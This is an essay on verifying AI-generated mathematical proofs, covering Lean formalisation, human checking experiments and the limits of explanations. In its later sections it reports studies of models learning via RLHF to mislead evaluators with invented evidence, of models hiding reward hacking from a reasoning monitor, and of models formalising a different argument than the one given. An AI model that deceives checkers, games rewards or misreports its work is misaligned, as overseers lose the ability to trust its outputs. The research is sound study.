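This is a zero-knowledge proof. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that, given secure encryption, every problem in NP has one. Whether a theorem has a Lean proof below a given length is in NP. In principle, Alpöge could have convinced everyone that he had a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without publishing a line of it. Interaction can produce a kind of certificate, but a checker who wants to understand the result has to ask questions aimed at that.

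### From the protocol to a conversation

A mathematician questioning an AI system does not have most of the protocol's guarantees. In sum-check, one false claim forces the prover to make another in nearly every round, so almost any random question exposes it. An ordinary proof can contain a single bad lemma among a thousand good ones, and a checker who examined ten at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Computer scientists can rewrite a formal proof so that any error shows up almost everywhere, but a program has to check the rewritten version, and a person would learn nothing from reading it.

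People also make mistakes when they check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for this by setting one limit on how often a check lets a false claim through in each round of questions and another on how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these limits are 30 and 10 per cent, a false claim survives one round at most 40 per cent of the time and, if the rounds fail independently, five rounds at most about 1 per cent of the time. Independence is doubtful when the checker lacks a concept the proof uses, because she may make the same mistake in every round.

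The assurance is also hard to pass on, unlike a Lean certificate, which anyone can rerun. Someone who reads the conversation afterwards cannot tell whether the questions were unpredictable or whether the checker left out exchanges that went badly.

### Smaller lemmas, test cases and rebuilding

Checkers often start by asking for the proof in smaller pieces. *MathCoPilot* (2026) describes a system that divides a theorem into lemmas and lets its user revise the plan. Of twelve problems that GPT-5.4 had failed to solve, the system proved nine in Lean immediately and a tenth after further work on individual lemmas.

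Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician who uses AI systems to put his own papers into Lean, relies on a similar division. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains that a paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations usually falls into five or six nearly separate parts that have to fit together at the end. He uses formal proofs of the parts as checkpoints, which let him take bigger risks with the rest. He lets the AI system write the Lean code with little help when he only wants to know whether a theorem is correct, but guides the definitions and statements himself when he wants to see how a proof or a whole field is organised.

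Choosing good test cases takes thought. Suppose a system claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, starting from 0. The first few values, 41, 43, 47 and 53, are all prime. A checker who asks the system for examples could receive forty that work, from n = 0 to n = 39. To find where the claim is most likely to fail, the checker might instead try n = 41, because 41 then divides every term. The value is 41 × 43, so the claim is false.

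A checker can also cover the next step of an argument and try to predict it. A wrong prediction may only mean that she has not understood the argument, but she then knows where to ask her next question. This tests understanding in Avigad's sense, as an ability.

Rebuilding part of the work without the system is more demanding. In August, Claude proved that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. Youness Lamzouri found the argument technically intricate and its main mechanism hard to see. In *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, Lamzouri (2026) replaced all the matrix methods with one inequality. This let him use Hugh Montgomery's 1973 theorem on the spacing of the zeros, in a recent version that does not assume the Riemann hypothesis. The new proof is shorter and makes the result less mysterious. The proportion in the theorem, 67.25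 per cent, matches one that Montgomery and a colleague had found decades earlier by assuming the hypothesis.

*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) treats such reconstruction as one of several sources of confidence, along with formal checking, independent reuse and public correction. It found no surviving confirmed substantive error in the main results of an OpenAI collection, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*. But it warns that formal proofs and later uses of the results do not mean that people have independently reconstructed every written proof. It also says that reviewers' judgments should remain open to correction.

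### Working through the Riemann proof

The attempts to explain the Riemann proof are the most ambitious example of collaborative checking so far. Kernels had already established that the theorem was true, so the people involved were trying to find out how the argument works. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expected that explaining, absorbing and rebuilding the result, which he calls digestion, would take some time. He thought having a human author to ask would help. Alpöge can explain the ideas he brought to the work, but Claude went well beyond him near the end, so even he still has much of the argument to learn.

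Rubinstein, who also checked the Lean code, wrote a guide with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini to aid study of the proof in the style of classical number theory. The guide was 164 pages long one day after the release and 265 pages long the day after that.

The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. The main inequality sets an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. The guide proves the two estimates from published theorems, for suitably chosen primes. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so the inequality remains unproved. It also works through the simplest case of the construction in full, lists what remains to be written, and identifies what it takes from the Lean code.

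Thirteen hypotheses are few enough for a number theorist to work with, unlike 17 million lines of Lean. She can choose one, see what it means in the simplest case, and ask an AI system to prove it or split it further. If an answer seems wrong, she can look for the corresponding statement in the Lean code.

Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), makes that last step easier. It divides the argument into 14 components and links 107 Lean declarations to the source. The argument has three stages:

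- **A bound on the primes.** The proof compares weighted counts of primes with their expected values. It shows that a certain combination of the differences stays below a limit only slightly larger than √x throughout some very long ranges of x.
- **No zeros to the right of the line.** A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would leave a trace in those ranges that the bound rules out.
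- **No zeros to the left.** The nontrivial zeros are symmetrical about the line, so a zero on the left would have a mirror image on the right, where there are none.

Kernels have checked the last two stages separately, with the bound as an explicit assumption. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the bound. The proof builds chains of about √x theta lifts, which are ways of carrying information from one family of highly symmetrical functions to another. Kernels accepted the bound as part of the complete proof, but the atlas records separate checks for only some parts of the bound's proof.

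On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, building on Rubinstein's guide and the shortened Lean proof. It too leaves the essential arithmetic bound unproved. Twelve days after the release, three accounts located the difficulty in the same place, but none explained it. The stages a number theorist could follow used methods that were already well understood. These accounts are still useful to a supervisor, who now knows which part of the proof to ask about.

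Readers can answer some questions about the code without a conversation. An interactive map called *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows every file as a rectangle. Its maker checked an online comment that nothing referred to 204 of the files, and found that every file except the main one is imported by at least one other file. The map is less dependable about what the files contain, because it colours them by field of mathematics using a program whose labels match a language model's only about half the time. This is noted on the page, but a reader who looked only at the colours would get a poor idea of the proof.

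### The Jacobian counterexample

People went further in digesting a much smaller result. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials, such as a rule that turns three numbers into three others. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map can undo such a map if its Jacobian, a measure of how it stretches space, has the same non-zero value everywhere. An equivalent version, over the complex numbers, is that if such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends two distant points to the same place either.

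Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions on 20 July 2026. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, record that Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and that the AI system Claude Fable did work leading to the map. They verified the counterexample in Isabelle, and others verified it in Lean on the day of the announcement. Anyone can confirm by hand that the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). It takes a little longer to check that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere.

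This makes the counterexample certain, but it still looks like a miracle, because the formula for the Jacobian could have contained more than a thousand other terms and they all cancel. The next day, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao set out to reduce the number of miracles, drawing on geometric explanations that had already appeared.

He started from ordinary multiplication of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. The cubic (z − 1)(z − 2)(z − 3) can arise in three ways, because any of its three factors could be the linear one. Three different pairs therefore have the same product, even after a rule fixes how to scale each pair. But if the linear factor was z − 1 and the cubic changes very slightly, the linear factor must still be the one with a root near 1, so no two nearby pairs have the same product. According to the conjecture,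 these two properties cannot occur together.

The conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, but the pairs form a curved shape in five dimensions. To deal with this, Tao fixed one coefficient of the cubic, which corresponds to choosing a slice. He considered three types of slice and found that only one makes the curved shape equivalent to ordinary space. A calculation confirms this, but he says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. When he wrote the resulting map in coordinates, he got the original counterexample after a simple change of variables. He says he discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations.

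In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried to explain the finished formula. They found simple properties that explain which products of variables appear in it, but not the numbers in front of them. In Tao's reconstruction, the calculation produces those numbers. Someone who has followed the reconstruction also knows which part of the construction to change to look for other examples, and which part nobody understands yet.

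Tao's example fits on three lines and uses mathematics he could easily learn, so his success is a poor guide to how long the Riemann proof will take. Neither case shows that collaborative checking catches mistakes, because both results were already certain. To test whether it does, researchers have to give people output that is sometimes wrong.

### Experiments with wrong answers

The most relevant experiment appears in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 125 undergraduates ten AI-generated solutions each to school-level word problems, in one of four formats. One group read plain text. The other three used displays that showed the reasoning as highlighted text, simple code or a diagram, with controls for moving through the steps.

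| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The students who used interactive displays also took slightly less time on average, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called all of them wrong would have scored 90 per cent, better than any group. The scores for finding the wrong step are more convincing, since students would not have reached them by guessing. Even those scores do not show that interaction caused the improvement, because the interactive displays also added colour, a summary and a panel that kept the problem in view. None of the students could ask the system questions.

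*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) gave people more to investigate. In one case, a mathematics undergraduate explored a 97-step solution with a tool that marked suspected errors and showed which later steps depended on them. She saw that the errors were concentrated in the calculations and traced one back through the steps that led to it. She also noticed that some errors had little effect, apparently because the model had caught and corrected them. This is a good example of active checking, but it involves one student, and the tool had already done much of the work of finding errors.

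Another approach is to make people think before they accept an output, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that these functions reduced overreliance, which is accepting wrong outputs, more than ordinary explanations did. People often found the most effective ones frustrating.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such devices on 214 people reviewing an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, a second had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the what-if group most often. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the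 one that received no prompt. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

The study's adjusted analysis of accuracy is hard to interpret because it reverses the raw results, both in the ranking of the four groups and in the comparison between tasks with and without errors. Most likely, the analysis scored right answers as wrong. If so, it favours prompting people to look for assumptions, even over giving no prompt, but settling the question requires a new analysis.

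More contact with the system does not necessarily make people more careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people worked on quizzes, summaries and travel plans with a language model whose answers had plausible false information added. People who read the task carefully and looked for specific details accepted less of the false information than people who skipped the careful reading, copied whole paragraphs and kept going back to the model. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. The study did not assign these habits, so careful people may simply have done better at everything.

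These experiments support a modest version of the fourth view. People catch more mistakes when they can see how the steps depend on one another, and some questions are probably better than others. But the tasks were school problems and everyday writing, and none of the experiments compared mathematicians who questioned a system about a research proof with mathematicians who only read the proof.

### Expert time

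Collaborative checking takes time from people who have little to spare. Taylor needed only about ten hours of classes before he could confidently check that AI-generated Lean code stated his results correctly, but he was checking his own papers and already knew what every statement was supposed to mean. A mathematician who has never worked with theta lifts would need far longer before she could ask a useful question about the Riemann proof.

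Better tools may help some people. Google DeepMind gave its research assistant to a few mathematicians, who used it to search the literature, run numerical experiments and find proofs. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports several successes, but also that other users found the tool less effective for their work.

When hundreds of new results arrive at once, nobody can question a system about all of them. If a kernel can check the proofs, it makes more sense for experts to examine the statements, unfamiliar definitions and the few arguments that other people will want to build on.

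### Who chooses the questions

A checker who learns about a proof by asking the system will tend to ask about whatever the system has pointed out to her. The forty confirming values of n² + n + 41 are all correct, but a checker who sees only those will reach the wrong conclusion.

Researchers have studied this danger in experiments on consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and a judge can question the adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews several of these experiments. It reports that when the single adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges do worse than when two advisers argue opposite sides. When the adviser was human, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser hid the relevant evidence.

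*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a similar result. With a single adviser, accuracy did not really change (51.25 to 48.75 per cent), but human judges who heard a debate corrected their mistakes. These advisers had instructions to argue for one side. An ordinary AI system may have no such aim, but a supervisor cannot assume that, and even an honest system can mislead her if it is confidently wrong.

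She can regain some control by imitating the verifier in sum-check. She can write down her test cases before she reads the explanation, choose lemmas at random, and ask a different system that has not seen the conversation the same question. None of this helps if she cannot judge the answers, and two systems trained on similar material may make the same mistake.

### Losing the skill of checking

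Collaborative checking depends on skills that people may lose when machines do most of the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), with examples such as industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person gets little practice while the machine works normally, yet has to step in when conditions are unusual and the job is hardest. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant still have the skills they gained from running it by hand, but their successors will not have them.

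Rubinstein, Tao and Lamzouri are in the position of those first supervisors, since they learned to judge proofs by writing and repairing their own. In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) applies the same concern to students, who may never acquire the skill. He proposes that students do a kind of mathematics themselves before handing it to a machine, and delegate only as much as they can independently verify.

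Osano argues that this worry is more justified for AI than it was for calculators. People feared the same loss from calculators, but mathematical ability did not collapse. Osano says calculators were safe because students learned the basics first and because a calculator could do only a limited part of the work, so students still had to set up the problem and judge the answer. An AI system can produce a plausible version of every part, including the explanation, and a beginner often cannot tell when it is wrong.

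Osano supports his rule with an argument but no measurements. The rule needs an exception for formal proofs, because a kernel can verify them for people who could not do so themselves. It fits the work left to people, such as reading a formal statement or deciding which case to test. Some of these checks are quick, but others require nearly as much knowledge as producing the work. Rebuilding a lemma without help gives the checker both practice and evidence, so a supervisor has a reason to do it occasionally even after a kernel has accepted the proof.

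Osano leaves open whether people have to construct mathematics themselves before they can check it, or whether this only seems necessary because universities have always taught it that way. The mathematicians now explaining the Riemann proof cannot settle the question, because they all learned the subject before AI systems could do it for them.

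## Fifth view: an explanation that cannot be tested gives false assurance

Sceptics who hold this view think explanations are dangerous because someone who lacks the skill to check a proof can still find an explanation of it convincing. A reader who cannot test the explanation has to judge it by how clear and confident it seems, and a wrong explanation can seem as clear and confident as a right one. If developers then train a system on these readers' verdicts, they reward whatever convinces the readers, whether or not it is true, and the system can learn to give false explanations without any intent to deceive.

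On this view, a supervisor may be better off with no explanation than with one she cannot test, because without an explanation she at least knows she has not checked the result.

### What a reader's acceptance is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system submits 1,000 proofs and 800 are right. Without explanations, a reader accepts 90 per cent of the right proofs and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 95 per cent of the right proofs and 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

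| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right proofs accepted, out of 800 | 720 | 760 |
| Wrong proofs accepted, out of 200 | 60 | 120 |
| All proofs accepted | 780 | 880 |
| Share of accepted proofs that are right | 92% | 86% |

The explanations lead the reader to accept 40 more correct proofs and 60 more incorrect ones. She probably feels surer of what she accepts, but her acceptance is now weaker evidence that a proof is correct.

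The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of her acceptance rate for right proofs to her acceptance rate for wrong ones. Before she reads a proof, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. Without explanations, she is three times as likely to accept a right proof as a wrong one, so her acceptance raises the odds to 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. With explanations, the ratio falls to about 1.6, and her acceptance raises the odds only to 6.3 to 1, or 86 per cent. If explanations raise her acceptance of right proofs to 95 per cent, they make her acceptance stronger evidence only if she accepts fewer than about 32 per cent of the wrong ones.

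This damage is easy to miss when the system is usually right. If 98 per cent of the proofs are right and the reader behaves as before, explanations raise the share of proofs she judges correctly from about 90 to 94 per cent. They would look like a success in an experiment that measured only her overall accuracy, although she catches 40 per cent of the wrong proofs instead of 70 per cent. She could score 98 per cent by accepting every proof unread, but she would then catch none of the wrong ones.

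In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had apparently helped people make decisions with AI. In the studies they tabulated, the AI system would have done better without the person. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent of the time with an AI system's help, but the system alone was right 87 per cent of the time. The explanations may have improved people's judgment, or may only have persuaded them to agree with a system that was usually right.

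### What people did with explanations

To separate these possibilities, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI system was about as accurate as an unaided person. Their 1,626 participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

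On the beer reviews, people who saw the system's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the system alone and 82 per cent for people alone. When an explanation of the answer was added, the figure was 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the other two tasks showed no significant gain either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

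Of these tasks, answering the logic questions is the closest to judging a proof. One of the researchers wrote an argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at about the same length, so participants could not spot a wrong answer because its argument was clumsily written. Explanations that argued for two options, instead of only the system's preferred one, seemed to do less harm when the system was wrong, but they did not improve overall accuracy.

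Book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong about a review, an explanation of its answer improved people's performance by 5 per cent. Most of these mistakes were ones that most people could see for themselves. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have stopped trusting the system after a few obvious mistakes. A supervisor of research mathematics seldom gets such quick and reliable feedback.

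Explanations can seem helpful even when they make no difference to accuracy. Among people who answered the logic questions, 63 per cent of those who saw one kind of explanation rated the AI system's help as useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites other experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. People who read an explanation before making up their own minds may also stay too close to the system's answer.

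Part of the problem is that people are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices work. After trying, people gave themselves lower ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They thought it arose partly because people confuse what they can work out while looking at a device with what they already know.

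Their experiments did not involve proofs, but a reader of a well-written proof is open to the same confusion. She can see every line, and each seems to follow from the last, so she feels that she understands the argument. She may discover that she doesn't only when she closes the paper and tries to reproduce the hard step. The fourth view's active checking therefore tests the reader's understanding as well as the proof.

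### When training rewards persuasion

Training on readers' verdicts can reward a model for exploiting these weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to get high scores from the second. An output's correctness affects its score only as far as the raters could judge it. Tao describes generative AI as "ungrounded", meaning that it optimises for outputs that look satisfactory and not for the property that this appearance is supposed to indicate.

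Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

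The study used two different reward models for the passages. For the programs, the reward was simply for passing the two easiest tests, because the researchers had noticed that people usually check programs with a few simple cases. This is how often the evaluators accepted a wrong output:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward based on judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
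| Passages, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' outputs were barely more accurate than before training. The evaluators spent about as long on each output, and the programmers wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become careless. On the passages, the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model kept its argument consistent and supported it with invented or carefully selected evidence. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the programmers relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

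These results need a large correction if they are used as evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to 482, so the model usually had no way to find the answer. The reward model never saw the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

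They then gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model that could reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. But they retried only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. They also found cut-off text in the programming task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

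In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defended withholding the passage from the reward model. They argued that a person with a few minutes cannot check a long article either, so the setup imitates a realistic supervisor. This is a weak defence of a claim about standard practice, but it makes the experiment more relevant to the fifth view. A reward model without the passage closely resembles the verifier that sceptics worry about, because it can judge an argument only by how it sounds.

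Even then, the damage does not seem inevitable. When Chandna and colleagues removed the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, although it was much lower than with the full text. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were right, and those models misled people far less often when wrong. Together, the two studies suggest that the danger depends heavily on what the party giving the reward can check.

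Google found a related effect in 2026, after it had accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts affect the reasoning a model wrote before its answer. Shortcuts are ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly, and researchers usually call this reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so they do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

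During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually accompany shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A supervisor who counted the model's references to shortcuts would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably risen by about a quarter.

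In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, such references stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run, and reasoning is different from an explanation for a reader. But developers can try to leave a model's reasoning alone, whereas under the third view they would reward explanations for their effect on a checker. The sneaky prover of Kirchner and colleagues also became better at fooling people, but unlike the models in these two cases, it had instructions to mislead.

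### Proofs that read well

Readers used to be able to judge a proof partly by how it was written. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also write mathematics terribly and emphasise the wrong things, so an editor could reject many bad submissions after a page or two. He says AI "has broken that signal" because its answers look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

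Tao also said that AI systems will "cheat like crazy" to reach a goal. This may be becoming less true. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, a larger share of the proofs that reach a reader will be right, which helps her a good deal but doesn't make her better at recognising the wrong ones.

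Tao values the signs of struggle in human proofs, which he calls natural friction. Even when a proof is right, AI polishing can remove this friction along with the typos and awkward phrasing, leaving a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

A supervisor uses signs of the author's difficulty to decide which steps to check. Suppose one step in a 100-step proof is wrong and she has time to check five closely. If she picks them at random, she has a 5 per cent chance of including the wrong one. If the writing shows that ten steps gave the author trouble, and the mistake is among them, picking her five from those ten raises her chance to 50 per cent. If the text is uniformly smooth, her chance is 5 per cent again. She does even worse if the text draws her attention to the easy steps, and the First Proof referees complained that AI systems gave those steps the most detail.

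Osano sees a similar problem for students. An AI system gives them the same kind of step-by-step explanation whether or not it is right, so the explanations that help them learn when it is right also make its errors more persuasive.

Human explanations can also persuade experts to accept a flawed proof. In 1993 Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a series of lectures at Cambridge, and the audience applauded. According to Live Science, a reviewer later found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to repair. The audience was hardly less expert than the reviewer, but nobody can test every step of such a proof while listening to it. The reviewer had the written argument and time to go through it.

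There is little direct evidence about how explanations affect people who judge AI-written proofs. The closest evidence comes from First Proof's referees, but no group of them saw the same proofs with a different explanation or none. We therefore cannot tell from their verdicts whether the explanations helped them find errors or hid errors from them. The sceptics' case about mathematics rests instead on experiments with other tasks and on the experience of mathematicians such as Tao.

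### When an explanation makes an error cheaper to find

Defenders of explanation can accept nearly all of this and reply that an explanation should give its reader something to check. Suppose a car drives to a town at 30 miles an hour and returns by the same road at 60, and an AI system wrongly gives the average speed as 45. It might explain that the two legs are equally long and so count equally, which puts the average halfway between the two speeds. A hurried reader may accept this because it sounds reasonable.

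The system might instead explain that if the town is 60 miles away, the outward trip takes two hours and the return takes one, so the car covers 120 miles in three hours, an average of 45 miles per hour. This explanation defends the same wrong answer as the first, but its mistake is much easier to find, because anyone can divide 120 by 3 and get 40.

Fok and Weld build a general theory on this point, arguing that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system reports whether there is a way through a maze. If each route passes 20 forks with two branches each, there are about a million routes, and a person who is given only the answer "yes" must search for one that works or trust the system. If the system also draws its route, the person can trace it in a few seconds. The drawn route works like a certificate,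 as a finished colouring does for a map.

Fok and Weld compared this theory with 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in only five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI system did better than either did alone. The same happened in just three of the other 24, and in those three the system's answer and confidence had been enough without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

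One of the five was a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier work, including the cognitive forcing functions of Buçinca and colleagues, had suggested that people need prompting to engage with an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance without such prompting. In their account, people compare the effort of doing a task with the effort of checking the explanation. Someone facing a hard maze has good reason to trace the route on the screen, but if checking it is as tiring as solving the maze, she may accept the answer unchecked.

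The later experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits this account. Their students found the wrong step more often when a display let them compare each step of the reasoning with the problem. The problems were simple enough that students could notice a bad calculation once they looked at it, just as people could see most of the system's mistakes on the book reviews.

The evidence thus supports explanations when the reader can compare them with something independent of the system, such as the maze itself or a sum she can do. Checking must also take clearly less effort than solving the problem, and the reader must be able to recognise an error when she reaches it. If developers train on her verdicts, these conditions must hold during training too. Chandna and colleagues changed the results by letting the models see the text the argument was about.

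A check of this sort may be able to show that a claim is true but not that it is false. If the drawn route runs into a wall, the system has made a mistake, but the maze may still have a way through. Likewise, a gap in an explanation shows that the argument fails as written, but the theorem may still be true. And drawing one line cannot prove that a maze has no way through.

Research mathematics meets these conditions unevenly. A number theorist can test a claim about a formula by plugging in numbers, and can often see whether an argument would also prove something false. An explanation of theta lifts gives her far less to test if she has never worked with them. She might need months of study to check it, so, by the account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, she will be tempted to accept it unchecked.

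Tao told Live Science that making AI systems write their proofs in a formally verified language would in principle solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong answers. In the example with invented numbers, a kernel would accept almost none of the wrong proofs, however well they read. Readers could then learn from the explanation without relying on it to know that the theorem is true. However, when Buzzard wrote in November, many of OpenAI's October results had no Lean code, or had code that did not state the main theorem. Those results depend on people reading a written proof, where persuasive writing can do the most harm.

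A persuasive explanation can also mislead someone about a certified theorem. The kernel verifies the formal statement, but many people will learn what that statement means from the explanation. If an account of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem played down the outside force, a reader could be certain of a stronger result than anyone had proved. She can easily guard against this by asking which line of the formal statement contains the force and reading that line herself.

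Fok and Weld also conclude that when a person has to judge a single answer, it hardly matters whether the explanation describes how the system reached that answer, a conclusion many researchers would resist. A route through a maze is equally good evidence if the system found it by some other method and drew it afterwards. Fok and Weld allow that a faithful explanation, one that describes the process that produced the result, may be useful for other purposes, such as finding faults in the system or predicting whether it will work on new problems.

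## Does the explanation describe the proof that was checked?

When a kernel accepts a Lean proof of a theorem, this shows that the written proof published beside it is right only if the two give the same argument. If the code proves the theorem in some other way, the theorem is still true, but nobody has checked the written argument.

The Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is 616,000 lines long, according to Gamburd. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of it with the written proof and found that the two differ. They argue that the Lean code gives no reason to exempt the written proof from ordinary peer review, though they do not say that the written proof is wrong.

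### A wrong argument with a valid certificate

Bastounis and colleagues begin with a school-level theorem, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a faulty proof based on the claims that p(x) factorises as (x − 1)(x + 1)², with a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, and that neither factor is negative. In fact the double root is at 1, and p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the faulty formula gives −1, while p(0) is 1.

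They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof with the correct roots, and the proof compiled. Someone who knew only that the model had formalised the text and that Lean had accepted the result would wrongly conclude that the text was sound.

In another of their examples, the model replaced the written argument even though it was correct. The theorem says that if A is a symmetric matrix, a square table of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped, then the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative. The written proof changes coordinates so that A has only zeros off the diagonal, which makes the trace of A² the sum of the squares of A's new diagonal entries. The Lean proof leaves A as it is and shows that the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of all of A's entries.

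The usual procedure predictably leads to these substitutions. A system receives a formal statement and a written proof, then revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of that statement. The written proof is only a guide, and if it contains a real mistake, the system must depart from it to succeed. A faithful translation would be much harder, because it would have to keep every definition, lemma and step of the original.

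### What differs in the Navier–Stokes proof

One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6 of the written proof, which limits how sharply the solution of a simple equation can vary when the equation's input is a function F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the written lemma uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean lemma uses m + 5. The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more about F, so the kernel's acceptance of it does not establish the written lemma.

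The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both proofs break F into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave of frequency k has size at most about 1/|k|^(m+4). Taking m derivatives multiplies this by up to |k|^m, and solving the equation contributes one more factor of |k|, which leaves about 1/|k|³. These terms have a finite sum because, in two dimensions, any power above 2 is enough for convergence. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose lemma that requires the fourth power, so it must assume one more derivative.

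The written calculation is correct given an earlier bound in the paper, so this mismatch does not indicate a mistake. But a reader has to do the calculation to find that out.

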